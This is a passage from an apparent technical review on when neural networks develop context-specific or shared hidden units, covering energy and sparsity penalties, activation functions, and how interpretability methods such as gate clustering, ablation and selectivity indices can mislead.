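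The size of the initial weights mattered less than it did for Flesch and colleagues. When Johnston and Fusi repeated the simulations with initial weights of typical size 0.001, 0.02 and 0.8, the critical mixture shifted but the results were otherwise similar. The optimiser may be part of the reason. Adam usually changes a weight by no more than about the learning rate in each step, here 0.001, so 400 steps can move it by up to 0.4. A typical initial weight into the hidden layer was about 0.05 in the main experiments, so training could reshape the units substantially, and even a weight of 0.8 could change by half its size.

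### New tasks, new stimuli and new contexts

A network that has already learned two contexts can face several kinds of novelty. Johnston and Fusi tested four:

| What was new | What they found |
|---|---|
| A further task in the two known contexts | Faster learning with low-dimensional inputs and with more earlier tasks |
| Stimuli with an unfamiliar value of an irrelevant feature, without retraining | Better performance with low-dimensional inputs; the number of earlier tasks made little difference |
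| A third context with the same rules as one of the first two | Faster learning with low-dimensional inputs |
| A third context with new random rules | Mixed results |

The input code explains the result for unfamiliar stimuli. In these tests, one irrelevant feature had the same value throughout training and the opposite value in testing. With disentangled inputs, this change shifts every input in the same direction and leaves the relevant features unchanged. With unstructured inputs, it replaces every input with one orthogonal to all the training inputs.

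When a new context is related to one the network has already learned, the network can reuse its existing solution once the new cue turns on the right units. Johnston and Fusi think this probably explains why explicitly modular networks learned related contexts faster.

Johnston and Fusi's evidence on unrelated contexts is weaker than their abstract suggests. They write in the abstract that non-modular representations help networks learn such contexts quickly. Among networks that had already learned one task, those with the most unstructured input did learn faster than those with fully disentangled input. But Johnston and Fusi also write that, over the full range of settings, both fewer earlier tasks and *lower*-dimensional inputs tended to speed up learning. The result for inputs is at odds with the one-task comparison, and they do not resolve the difference.

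These tests also cannot isolate the effect of having context-specific units, because the networks with such units were the ones with low-dimensional inputs. Low-dimensional inputs make many tasks easier to learn whatever the hidden layer does. A cleaner test would give two networks the same input but force one of them to share its units across contexts.

Shared structure between tasks can help or hinder learning. In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, recurrent networks reused the same patterns of activity whenever tasks had a step in common, such as remembering an angle. After initial training, they could learn new tasks quickly by rearranging these patterns. But in *The effects of task similarity during representation learning*, Menghi, Johnston and colleagues found that people who trained on tasks with similar low-dimensional structure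 performed worse than people who trained on dissimilar tasks.

It is also unclear how pathways such as AB, AC and BC would adapt to a new context, because the transfer test by Jarvis and colleagues added a new property instead. For a context related to A, the new cue would have to turn on AB and AC and turn off BC, which seems no harder than turning on a group specific to A. An unrelated context could be harder to learn, because every pathway already serves at least two contexts and changing its output weights would disturb them.

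### Why two contexts cannot settle the question

Johnston and Fusi define their measures for any number of contexts, but they trained their networks on two. They added a third only in the transfer tests, after training on the first two, and measured how fast the network learned, not how its units divided up the three contexts. Both studies by Flesch and colleagues also used two contexts. *When and why modular representations emerge*, the January 2026 revision of Johnston and Fusi's paper, widens the claim from context-dependent behaviour to complex behaviour in general. Its abstract keeps the condition that the input be low-dimensional and does not mention the number of contexts.

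Three different accounts of how units get their gates are hard to tell apart with two contexts but diverge with three:

| Account | Two contexts | Three contexts |
|---|---|---|
| Each unit is on in one context | A, B | A, B, C |
| Each unit is on in all contexts except one | A, B | AB, AC, BC |
| The random signs of the context weights fix the gates | 67% of responsive units on in one context, 33% in both | 43% on in one context, 43% in two, 14% in all three |

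(The first two rows leave out units that are on in every context.)

Jarvis and colleagues' result for three contexts fits the second row. It also counts against the third row as a general explanation. Random signs would leave as many units on in one context as in two, but Jarvis and colleagues found no single-context group when they clustered the units. Random signs could still explain the result of Flesch and colleagues, whose networks had far larger initial weights.

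Contextual fraction and subspace specialisation would also lead to different conclusions about the three-context network. Its contextual fraction would be zero, because every unit is on in at least two contexts. Contexts A and B have two of their three active groups in common, so if the common group and the three shared groups all respond equally strongly to a difference between items, the overlap between the two contexts' directions is (2/3)², or 0.44. If the overlap for other variables is higher, as one would expect when gates depend only on context, subspace specialisation is above zero. By the criteria of Johnston and Fusi, such a network would count as implicitly modular.

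The number of contexts is not the only difference between the experiments:

| | Jarvis and colleagues | Johnston and Fusi | Flesch and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contexts | 3, 4 or 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Item code | One-hot, 8 items | 7 binary features, in codes from disentangled to unstructured | Overlapping images of 25 blob positions |
| Outputs | Many properties, some valid in every context | 1 to 20 classifications with independent rules in each context | One reward value |
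| Hidden units | 700 | 200 | 100 |
| Typical initial weight | 10⁻⁷ | About 0.05 | 0.01 in the rich regime |

Input coding is unlikely to explain why the three-context networks lack context-specific units. Jarvis and colleagues use a one-hot code that gives every item its own direction, much like the unstructured inputs of Johnston and Fusi, but they code the context separately, so the canary in context A still resembles the canary in context B. Their 24 inputs span only ten dimensions, and a linear readout cannot solve the task. In this respect, they resemble the low-dimensional inputs for which Johnston and Fusi found context-specific units.

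The outputs could matter more. Jarvis and colleagues included properties that apply in every context, which gives pathways shared by many contexts an advantage early in training. Johnston and Fusi drew the rules for each context independently, so on average the contexts had no common structure to learn.

Even so, the head-start argument from the previous section predicts some sharing in a three-context version of their task. Before the common pathway has learned anything, independent rules add up like perpendicular vectors, so a pathway that is on in one, two or three contexts has a singular value s proportional to 1, √2 or √3, respectively. Once the common pathway has learned the average rule, single-context and two-context pathways again have equal singular values, so they differ only in the head start.

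The size of the head start depends on the initial weights. If they are 0.0001, a two-context pathway grows to about 0.18 by the time the common pathway has learned, while a single-context pathway reaches only 0.02. If they are 0.05, the values are about 0.58 and 0.28, so single-context units would be much better placed to contribute to the solution. Most of the specialised units in such an experiment should therefore be on in two of the three contexts when the initial weights are very small. A mixture of single-context and two-context units is more likely with weights like those Johnston and Fusi used.

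## How do activation functions, energy costs and sparsity change the answer?

Jarvis and colleagues trained their networks to minimize error alone, with no penalty for large weights or high activity. Other researchers penalize one or both, because such penalties are common in machine learning and because neural activity uses energy in the brain. The arithmetic for the three-context network suggests that the two penalties have different effects.

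Once the common pathway has learned its part, a pathway that is on only in context A and a pathway that is off only in A must make opposite contributions. Both can use the same weights, except that the output weights have opposite signs, so a penalty on weight size favours neither. ReLU units also need context weights to set their gates. If a unit's item weights lie between −r and r, it needs a weight of about r from each context in which it should be on for every item, and about −r from each context in which it should be off. With three contexts, both kinds of unit therefore need three context weights of magnitude about r, and the penalty still favours neither.

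A penalty on activity breaks the tie. With three contexts, the pathway that is off only in A is on in two, while a context-specific pathway is on in one, so the first has twice the summed squared activity. With C contexts, it has C − 1 times as much. A strong enough penalty should therefore push the network towards context-specific units, despite the head start that shared pathways gain early in training. This prediction follows from the formulas, but Jarvis and colleagues did not test it.

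### A condition for separate units

Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues work out exactly when an energy cost separates two variables in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*. Their network is a linear autoencoder, which encodes some variables in its hidden units and must recover them perfectly from a weighted sum of those units. The hidden activities may not be negative, as in a ReLU layer. Among all codes that satisfy these requirements, the theory looks for the one with the lowest cost:

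cost = average squared activity + λ × (sum of all squared weights)

A code is modular in this theory if each unit depends on at most one variable. Suppose a unit mixes two variables, s₁ and s₂, which both average zero:

z = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + b

The constant b must be large enough to keep z from going negative, and any larger value wastes energy. Two separate units, w₁s₁ + b₁ and w₂s₂ + b₂, need constants of their own. If the variables are uncorrelated, the parts of the energy that come from their variation are the same either way, and mixing is cheaper when

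b² < b₁² + b₂²

Whether mixing saves energy depends on how low s₁ and s₂ can go at the same time. If both can reach their lowest values at once, the mixed unit needs b = b₁ + b₂, whose square is always larger than b₁² + b₂². If they never do, b can be smaller and mixing may save energy.

Two small datasets, each with four equally likely points, show both outcomes. In the first, the points are the corners of a square, (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). In the second, they are the corners of a diamond, (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The separate code has one unit for s₁ and one for s₂. The mixed code rotates these axes by 45 degrees, so its units follow (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and (s₁ − s₂)/√2. Both codes allow perfect recovery and have the same weight cost.

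| | Square | Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Constant per unit, separate code | 1 | 1 |
| Constant per unit, mixed code | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| Energy from variation, either code | 2 | 1 |
| Total energy, separate code | **4** | 3 |
| Total energy, mixed code | 6 | **2** |

The square favours separate units and the diamond favours mixed ones. In the diamond, s₁ is always zero when s₂ is at its lowest, so the mixed units can use a smaller constant.

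### Why range matters more than independence

Earlier theory showed that statistically independent variables get separate units. The square fits that rule, since knowing s₁ gives no information about s₂. But if (1, 1) and (−1, −1) each occur 40% of the time and the other two corners 10% each, the variables have a correlation of 0.6 and the energies are still 4 and 6. This is because the constants depend only on which combinations occur, not on how often, and rotating the drawing does not change the total variation. Conversely, the variables in the diamond are uncorrelated, but the lowest-energy code still mixes them.

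The general theorem by Dorrell and colleagues covers correlated variables too. With each variable measured from its mean, and its sign chosen so that its lowest value lies no further from the mean than its highest, the best code is modular exactly when every pair of nonzero weights satisfies

(lowest w₁s₁ + w₂s₂)² + 2w₁w₂ × covariance > (w₁ × lowest s₁)² + (w₂ × lowest s₂)²

For the four corners of the square, with covariance c, this condition reduces to |w₁w₂| + w₁w₂c > 0, which holds whenever the correlation is imperfect.

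The condition can also be stated geometrically for uncorrelated variables. An ellipse centred on the mean extends along each axis as far as that variable's lowest value, and the best code is modular if the smallest convex shape around the data encloses this ellipse. In both examples the ellipse is a circle of radius 1, which fits inside the square but sticks out of the diamond. λ does not appear in the condition because separate units also minimise the weight cost, so only the activity cost can favour mixing.

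### What the condition implies for contexts

Dorrell and colleagues do not study context cues, and by "modular" they do not mean "context-specific". If the variables are item and context, and every item occurs in every context, their theory favours units that each encode only the item or only the context. Such units can reproduce both variables, but no weighted sum of them solves the XOR problem. The theory only describes how to encode variables that the network already has using little energy.

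A closer match sets s₁ to the answer due in context A and s₂ to the answer due in context B, with each zero in the other context. If the answers are +1 and −1, the four inputs form the diamond, and the linear theory favours mixed units. If the answers are 1 and 0, the inputs are (1, 0), (0, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). Separate units then need no constant and use 0.5 units of energy, while the code turned by 45 degrees uses 1. So the values used for the answers can change which code uses less energy.

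In the diamond, ReLU units can also each respond to only one of the four points, which linear units cannot do. One unit responds to +1 in context A, another to −1 in A, and two more to the corresponding answers in B. These units need no constant, and only one is on at a time, so the total energy is 1, half that of the mixed linear code. The weight cost is larger, however, because four units now feed the outputs. If activity is penalized heavily enough relative to weights, ReLU gating therefore favors context-specific units even where the linear theory predicts mixing.

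### Tests in nonlinear networks

The condition is exact only for the linear case, but Dorrell and colleagues found the same tendencies in several nonlinear networks. In one task, the input was a 9 × 9 image, divided into nine regions, with a single bright pixel. A network with 25 hidden units had to report which region contained the pixel ("where") and the pixel's position within that region ("what"). With ReLU units and penalties on activity and weights, the hidden layer split into two populations, one for each answer. Without these constraints, the units responded to both "where" and "what".

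The researchers then changed which combinations of "what" and "where" appeared in training:

- Removing combinations from one corner of the 9 × 9 grid of possible pairs produced mixed units, although removing a single pair was not enough.
- Removing pairs along the diagonals, including one from each corner, did not.
- Repeating some pairs, which makes the variables correlated but keeps every pair possible, caused less mixing than cutting a corner that created the same statistical dependence.

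A nonlinear autoencoder of three variables behaved similarly, as did an image model with strongly penalised weights and hidden units that could take only a few discrete values.

Dorrell and colleagues also tested the prediction in recurrent ReLU networks, whose hidden units feed back into one another over time. They trained the networks with an activity penalty to produce two waves of different frequencies. If the ratio of the frequencies is irrational, the waves eventually come close to every combination of values, so their joint range fills a square. If one frequency is twice the other, the square is missing corners. For example, cos(2t) equals 1 whenever cos(t) equals −1, so the two waves never reach −1 together. As predicted, units specialised in one frequency when the ratio was irrational and mixed the two when one frequency was twice the other. Units also specialised at ratios such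 as 3:2, because enough of the corners remained.

The same idea may explain a disagreement between two recordings from the entorhinal cortex, a brain area with cells that track an animal's position. When the animals learned where rewards were, the cells kept a purely spatial code in one experiment, but their code shifted towards the rewards in the other. The first experiment included periods with randomly placed rewards, so every combination of position and reward could occur, whereas the second used fixed reward sites. Dorrell and colleagues trained a linear recurrent network on a simulated version of the task, and mixed units appeared only when the rewards were fixed in every room.

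Their simulations also show how an analysis can make units appear to have mixed selectivity when they do not. A network tracked three objects whose positions were correlated, and each unit encoded the position of only one object. An experimenter who knew about only two of the objects would have classified the units for the third as responding to both known objects.

Rare combinations are a weak point of the theory because it requires perfect recovery even of combinations that hardly ever occur. When Dorrell and colleagues gave one corner of the square a probability of 1% and penalized errors only lightly, the network ignored that corner and mixed the variables. The proof that a full range leads to separate units extends to energy costs that grow faster than activity. If the cost is proportional to activity, the proof shows only that separate units are no worse than mixed ones.

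### A sparsity penalty on the weights

Another kind of penalty applies only to the weights. In *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) trained a network with three hidden layers of 300 ReLU units on five arithmetic rules. The input was a pair of seven-digit binary numbers, a and b, and the rules were a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b). Each rule had its own block of seven outputs.

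The training objective included an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the weights. It pushes a weight toward zero equally hard however small the weight gets, so it can drive useless weights to practically zero. An L2 penalty uses the squares of the weights instead and pushes less as a weight shrinks, so many weights stay small but nonzero.

To find out what each weight contributes, Shi and colleagues set it to zero, leave all the others unchanged, and measure the average squared change in each rule's outputs. They divide by the rule's average squared output, so that rules with large outputs do not dominate. This gives every weight five effect sizes, one per rule. The modularity score M summarises them for each weight matrix:

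1. For each rule, keep the effects of the top quarter of weights and set the rest to zero.
2. For each weight, divide its five effects by their total to get the shares p₁ to p₅.
3. Calculate the weight's concentration, (p₁² + … + p₅² − 0.2) / 0.8.
4. Average the concentrations, counting each weight in proportion to its total effect.

A weight that affects only one rule has a concentration of 1. The concentration falls to 0.375 for a weight that affects two rules equally, 0.17 for three rules and 0 for all five. The cut-off in the first step can exaggerate specialisation, because a weight just above it for one rule and just below it for the others counts as fully specialised. Weighting by total effect limits this problem.

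Each condition had 30 training runs. For the following medians, Shi and colleagues estimated the effect of removing each weight from gradients, which is faster than silencing the weights one at a time:

| Penalty strength | First hidden layer | Second hidden layer | Third hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.278 | 0.375 | 0.277 |
| 1 | weakly specialised | 0.440 | 0.481 |
| 5 | weakly specialised | intermediate | 0.883 |
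| 10 | weakly specialised | intermediate | 0.874 |

(The values refer to the weights into each layer after 5,000 passes through the training data. The penalty strengths are five times the coefficients in the training objective.)

Without the penalty, weights were typically about as concentrated as a weight shared by two or three rules. With a strong penalty, most of the effect in the third layer came from weights that mattered mainly for one rule. The first layer remained shared, as in the two-hidden-layer networks of Jarvis and colleagues. In separate comparisons at a penalty strength of 5, L2 produced less specialisation in the deeper layers than L1.

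Shi and colleagues also tested whether the weights selected for one rule were enough to perform it, by silencing all the others in every layer. The remaining network still performed that rule fairly well and the other rules less well. The selected weights could also be combined for a new calculation without retraining. Passing a + b from the addition weights to the multiplication weights, together with a, gave a(a + b). This reuse also worked in networks trained without the penalty, so it did not require sparsity, but the penalty made the selected sets much smaller.

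### What the weight scores reveal about units

Specialised weights are closely linked to specialised units in the last hidden layer, although one does not imply the other in general. The gradient estimate for a weight into a third-layer unit is the product of two factors. The first depends on the weight and the activity that passes through it, and is the same for all five rules. The second is the squared size of the unit's output weights to the rule being considered. All the weights into one unit therefore have the same shares p₁ to p₅ before the cut-off. A high M in the third layer means that most of the effect passes through units whose output weights go mainly to one rule's block.

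The depth pattern may have a simple explanation. The sparse penalty removes output connections that contribute little, and the separate output blocks allow a unit to serve a single rule. First-layer weights affect the outputs through many later units, so their effects spread across rules. Shi and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on how easily a sparse penalty can separate the features in each layer.

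M can't show how gates depend on context, because its task has no contexts. Every input has targets for all five rules, and no cue selects one of them. Whether a unit is on therefore depends only on the pair of numbers it receives, so no unit can be context-specific. The result does show that a sparsity penalty can lead different units to send their activity to different rules' outputs. Testing whether the penalty also separates their gates would require a rule cue and a single block of outputs shared by all the rules.

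### Competition between groups of units

One can also build the separation into the network, so that training determines only what to separate. In *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, Rossigneux and Haroun (2026) divide a hidden layer into groups. For each image, the network silences every group except the one with the strongest overall activity. An extra term in the training objective, which does not use the images' labels, rewards a clear winner for each image and even use of the groups over many images.

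An image classifier for 100 ImageNet classes, with four groups in the second of its three fully connected layers, reached 57.8% accuracy, compared with 58.8% for the ordinary network. The mutual information between the winning group and the image's class rose from 0.036 to 0.649, out of a maximum of 1.39 for four groups. Some groups responded mainly to broad categories such as dogs or vehicles. With 16 groups, accuracy was 56.8%, and the groups tended to subdivide the categories found with fewer groups.

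To test whether the groups mattered for their own classes, Rossigneux and Haroun assigned each class to the group that won most often and then silenced one group at a time:

| | Drop for the group's own classes | Drop for other classes |
|---|---|---|
| Competition, second layer | 22.4 points | 11.4 points |
| Ordinary network, second layer | 32.2 points | 21.6 points |
| Competition, third layer | 27.3 points | 9.2 points |
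| Ordinary network, third layer | 19.9 points | 13.1 points |

In the second layer, the difference between the two drops is about 11 points with or without competition, so this test gives little evidence that competition made the groups more specialised. The third layer gives better evidence, with a difference of 18 points with competition and 7 without. Forcing a choice between groups in the first fully connected layer lowered accuracy, but doing so in later layers did not, which again suggests that early features are useful to many classes.

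These groups specialise in kinds of images, not in contexts. An image's correct label never changes, so the network resembles one that gates by item. The competition also lets other groups switch a unit off even when its own summed input is positive. An ordinary ReLU unit has no such gate, so the limits on single-unit gating patterns do not apply to these units. The experiment shows that a classifier can work nearly as well with separate groups, but not that it would form them without the competition.

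### Recurrent networks and task clusters

In recurrent networks trained on many tasks, a cue often tells the network which task to perform, so the tasks act as contexts. One influential early network learned 20 tasks from neurophysiology, such as remembering a direction or choosing the stronger of two stimuli. To see which units took part in which tasks, researchers calculated each unit's *task variance*, the variance of its activity across the stimuli of a task. For tasks A and B, they compared the two values:

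fractional task variance = (variance in A − variance in B) / (variance in A + variance in B)

The measure is 1 for a unit that responds to the stimuli only in task A, −1 for one that responds only in task B, and 0 for one that responds equally in both. A unit whose activity is constant throughout a task has no variance in that task, so it counts as uninvolved even though it is on.

The units formed clusters, each with high variance in a subset of the tasks. Two of the tasks form a two-context problem: the same stimuli vary in two ways, and the cue determines which variation matters. For these tasks, the distribution of fractional variances had peaks near 1, −1 and 0. Silencing the units near 1 or −1 impaired performance only in the corresponding context, while silencing those near 0 impaired performance in all the decision tasks. So this network had a group of units for each context and a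 shared group needed for both.

With three contexts, the same three peaks could appear even if every unit served two contexts. Comparing contexts A and B gives 0 for unit AB from the earlier example, 1 for AC and −1 for BC. AC and BC therefore look specific to one context, although each is also on in C. Comparing all the contexts together avoids this mistake, which a pairwise measure can make.

*Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, by Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo, explains what such clusters do. Their networks learned 15 tasks, usually with the softplus activation function, ln(1 + eʰ). Softplus is a smooth version of the ReLU whose output is always above zero, so a unit never switches off completely. The training objective penalised both activity and weights.

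The researchers split each task into periods, such as stimulus, memory and response, and calculated each unit's variance in each period. The units clustered more by the kind of computation than by task, which fits the reuse of activity patterns described earlier. For example, the shared pattern for remembering a direction was a *ring attractor*, a ring of stable states with one position for each direction. Silencing a cluster that was active during delayed responses impaired only the tasks with delayed responses. It distorted the stable patterns in the response period but not in the stimulus period.

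Such sharing does not seem to result from a shortage of units, because Driscoll and colleagues still found it in much larger networks trained without noise. This agrees with the results of Jarvis and colleagues, although in Driscoll and colleagues' networks the tasks share a pattern of activity over time.

### Why nonnegative units align with functions and tanh units do not

Single units specialize less in networks that use the tanh function, which gives outputs between −1 and 1. Driscoll and colleagues counted how many entries in the table of units and task periods were below 15% of the maximum variance. Networks with nonnegative activation functions had many such entries, so each unit took part in only some of the computations. Tanh networks had far fewer. But when task periods were grouped by similar activity, the grouping was much the same in the tanh networks, so they had implicit modularity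 without explicit modularity.

An energy cost explains the difference. In the earlier drawing of explicit modularity, with points at (1, 0) and (3, 0) for context A and at (0, 1) and (0, 3) for context B, the average squared activity is 5. Rotating the drawing by 45 degrees doesn't change any point's distance from the origin. If units can be negative, the energy is therefore still 5, and the energy cost favours neither orientation.

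If the units must be nonnegative, the turned drawing is not allowed, because the first unit would have activities of −0.71 and −2.12 in context B. Adding a constant of 2.12 removes the negative values but raises the average energy to 9.5. The unturned drawing needs no constant. So when different functions require perpendicular directions and activity is penalized, the lowest-energy arrangement can give each function its own units. The same reasoning applies to the square and the diamond, though the diamond shows that it has exceptions.

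The argument is only approximate for tanh. Tanh is nearly linear for small inputs, so rotating the activity makes little difference. Large inputs push units towards their limits of −1 and 1, and rotating the activity then changes what the network computes. A ReLU ties function to single units even without an energy cost, because each unit has its own gate. This is why the ReLU networks of Jarvis and colleagues could develop groups with regular gating patterns without an activity penalty.

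Nonnegativity may be only part of the explanation. In a large comparison of networks trained on the 20 tasks, the activation function affected the number of clusters more than the initial weights or the strength of the penalties did. Most networks with ReLU or softplus units had more than five clusters, while most tanh networks had the minimum of two. But networks with a rectified tanh, whose output stays between 0 and 1, also formed few clusters. An upper limit on activity may therefore discourage specialised units even when activity can't be negative.

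## What can interpretability methods reveal about the strategy of the units?

A network that shares units across contexts can look modular in one analysis and mixed in another, so any claim about its strategy depends partly on the method used. Methods differ mainly in what they treat as the parts of a network. Researchers who read, cluster or silence single units assume that units are meaningful parts. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) calls this the privileged bases hypothesis. Under the weaker linear representation hypothesis, a network may store information along any direction in the joint activity of its units, with single units as a special case. Researchers then have to learn these directions from data, and the learning can itself introduce structure.

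### Reading gates and average activity

The most direct method is to present every input and record which units are on. With eight items and three contexts, this gives each unit a list of 24 ones and zeros, which shows whether the unit is on in one context or several. A unit that is on for many inputs may still have little effect on the output, because its output weights can be close to zero. In the blob task, for example, Flesch and colleagues silenced the units that were on in both contexts without reducing accuracy.

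A list of ones and zeros also gives activities of 0.001 and 3 the same value. One can instead average each unit's activity within each context and apply a cut-off, as Johnston and Fusi do for their contextual fraction. But the scale of a ReLU unit is arbitrary. Suppose a unit averages 0.5 in context A and 0.02 in context B. With a cut-off of 0.01, it counts as active in both. If we divide its incoming weights by ten and multiply its output weights by ten, the network computes the same function, but the averages fall to 0.05 and 0.002, and the unit counts as specific to A.

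Averaging a unit's activity over items also hides differences between the items. One unit in the earlier item-gated XOR solution has an activity of 4 for the canary in A, 2 for the canary in B and 0 for the salmon in both contexts. Its averages are 2 in A and 1 in B, so it seems selective for context A, although its gate depends only on the item.

An index can make such confusions harder to notice. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) measures how selective a unit is for a class of images by

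selectivity = (highest class average − average over the other classes) / (sum of the two)

With contexts as the classes, a context-specific unit scores 1 and a unit that is equally active everywhere scores 0. The item-gated unit scores (2 − 1)/(2 + 1), or 1/3. A unit that is equally active in A and B and off in C also scores 1/3, because its average over the other two contexts is half its highest average. With n contexts, a unit that is on in all but one scores 1/(2n − 3), which is 0.2 for four contexts and 0.14 for five. The regular pattern that Jarvis and colleagues found therefore looks less selective as contexts are added.

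Units with tanh or softplus activation have no off state, so for them only averages or variances are available.

### Clustering the gates

With hundreds of units, even exact lists of gates are hard to survey. Jarvis and colleagues group them with a simple algorithm:

1. Train the ReLU network several times from different small random weights.
2. Every 100 steps, record whether each unit is on for each input.
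3. Stack all the records into one table, with a row for each unit at each recording and a column for each input.
4. Divide the rows into k clusters with k-means.

A single run with 700 units and 8,000 steps would give 80 recordings, or 56,000 rows of 24 numbers. K-means starts with k provisional centres, assigns each row to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its rows, and repeats. Since the rows contain only ones and zeros, a centre's value for an input is the share of its rows in which the unit is on for that input. Values near 0 or 1 indicate a clear gating pattern, while a value of 0.6 indicates a mixture.

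Recording throughout training makes it easier to find patterns that appear early, such as the common pathway. Repeating the training reduces the influence of chance differences that don't affect the network's function, such as two units splitting a role that one unit has in another run.

Jarvis and colleagues tried different numbers of clusters on the three-context task. Two clusters gave a common pattern and a pattern for contexts B and C. With three clusters, the common cluster also included units that were on only in A and C, so its values for context B were visibly below 1. Four clusters gave the common pathway and the three two-context pathways.

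To choose k, they built a gated network from each set of clusters and measured the mean squared difference between its outputs and those of the ReLU network. They then looked for the "elbow", the point after which adding clusters reduces this difference only slightly, and found it at four clusters. This is a stronger criterion than how tidy the clusters look, because it tests whether the gates reproduce the ReLU network's outputs.

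Choosing k still requires judgement. Jarvis and colleagues also point out that the method requires each cluster to have a consistent gate for each input throughout training. If many units switched patterns, their recordings from before and after the switch would enter the same table as though they came from different units, and a cluster could then describe a temporary stage of training.

K-means can also hide a small minority of units. If 5% of the rows in the AB cluster came from units that were on only in context A, the centre's values for context B would be 0.95 instead of 1, which is easy to miss in a colour plot. K-means also treats every row equally, so a unit with negligible weights counts as much as one that contributes a large part of the output. Four clean clusters are therefore good evidence that context-specific units are rare in this network, but not proof that there are none.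 The matching outputs make it unlikely that such units contribute much.

For a task with only 24 inputs, one could avoid choosing k by listing the distinct gating patterns at the end of training and summing the contributions of the units that share each pattern.

### Silencing a pathway in the three-context network

Ablation shows whether units matter, which gates cannot. But if units correct one another's errors, the effect of silencing them is easy to misread. Take the canary again, with one property due in each of the three contexts, and silence pathway AC, which is off in context B. Each cell lists the outputs for "yellow" (due in A), "lives in trees" (due in B) and "sings" (due in C):

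| Context | Intact network | Without AC |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0, 0 | 2/3, 2/3, −1/3 |
| B | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| C | 0, 0, 1 | −1/3, 2/3, 2/3 |

The largest errors concern "lives in trees", a property that belongs to B and that AC normally suppresses in A and C. A researcher would probably make the mistake described earlier for BC and label AC as the units for A and C.

The result also depends on the scoring. With a cut-off of 0.5, the network still labels the canary yellow in context A, so a test of that property alone would find no damage. Silencing the common pathway instead leaves outputs of 2/3, −1/3 and −1/3 in context A, which are all correct at the same cut-off. The common pathway supplies a third of the correct output, but this scoring would make it seem irrelevant to context-specific properties.

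Silencing units one group at a time can't reveal how the groups interact. In context A, silencing either the AC group or the AB group gives a summed squared error of 2/3. Silencing both makes all three outputs 1/3, and the error is still 2/3, although adding the separate effects would predict twice the increase in error.

*Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports the opposite in a small image classifier, where removing some pairs of units did more harm than the two single removals combined. Such units are redundant because they carry the same feature, so either can replace the other. In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) exhaustively lesioned a small network that played an arcade game, comparing single lesions with simultaneous lesions of several elements, because functions often arise from interactions among elements.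 A network with four pathways would have only 16 combinations to test, but with hundreds of separate units, one must first group the units or sample combinations.

### Zero or average activity

Researchers can silence a unit by setting its activity to zero or to its average over the dataset. The average keeps later layers closer to their usual inputs, but it can make a unit active in contexts where it is normally off. The earlier units P and Q, for example, are both on only in context A, where half of P's activity minus half of Q's gives the required correction of 1 for the canary and −1 for the salmon. P's activity is 3 for the canary in A, 1 for the salmon in A and 0 in B, so replacing it with its average would set it to 1 even in B.

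| | Canary in A | Salmon in A | Canary in B | Salmon in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| P set to zero | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| P set to its average | 0 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Setting P to zero damages performance only in context A, whereas setting it to its average across contexts damages both answers in context B, where the unit normally does nothing. When studying context-specific units, it is therefore safer to set them to zero or to their average within each context.

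The choice between zero and average ablation may matter less in large models. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared the two on groups of neurons that attribution methods had selected in language models. The resulting drops in accuracy had correlations of 0.80 or higher.

### Does selectivity predict the effect of ablation?

The units most selective for a context may not contribute most to performance there, so measuring selectivity does not replace ablation. In the three-context arithmetic, silencing the pathway for A in the alternative solution with one pathway per context adds a squared error of 2/3 in context A only. Silencing the less selective pathway AC in the shared solution adds 2/3 in each of two contexts, or twice the total error, because AC is active in both.

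Early evidence from image classifiers was mixed. According to the review *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018), Morcos and colleagues found little relationship between a unit's class selectivity and the damage caused by ablating it. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) argued in response that averaging over classes hides the damage. In a network that recognised 365 kinds of place, ablating a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it severely impaired recognition of places with beds. A selective unit can thus be important for its own class while barely affecting average accuracy, so an ablation study of contexts should report accuracy for each context separately.

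A clear ablation effect shows that a trained network uses its selective units but, as *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) points out, it cannot show that the network needed to learn them. Leavitt and Morcos tested whether networks need class selectivity by penalising it during training. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) summarises their finding that networks largely did not need class selectivity and that some performed better with less of it.

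More recent tests in language models give little support to selectivity as a guide to a unit's causal role. In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) borrowed a method from brain imaging. They compared units' responses to ten stories about false beliefs and ten about outdated photographs to find units for reasoning about other people's beliefs, and compared responses to hard and easy arithmetic to find units for mathematics. They then silenced the most selective 1% of units in 11 language models and five vision-language models.

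Silencing the selected units did not reduce accuracy significantly more than silencing random units or the least active ones. On one mathematics benchmark, silencing the *least* active units did more harm. Silencing units selected with arithmetic also impaired performance on the belief-reasoning tests more than silencing those selected with the belief stories. The small sets of stories and sums may have picked out the wrong units, so the study is better evidence against this way of selecting units than against specialised units in general.

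Redundancy can also hide a unit's contribution. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) selected between 53 and 92 of the 9,216 neurons in BERT, an older language model, that helped a classifier recognise AI-written text. Replacing their activities with averages made almost no difference for five of the six text generators tested. For GPT-4's text, accuracy fell by 0.03 percentage points, compared with 0.01 when randomly chosen neurons were replaced instead. The classifier had access to all the neurons, and many of the others carried the same information.

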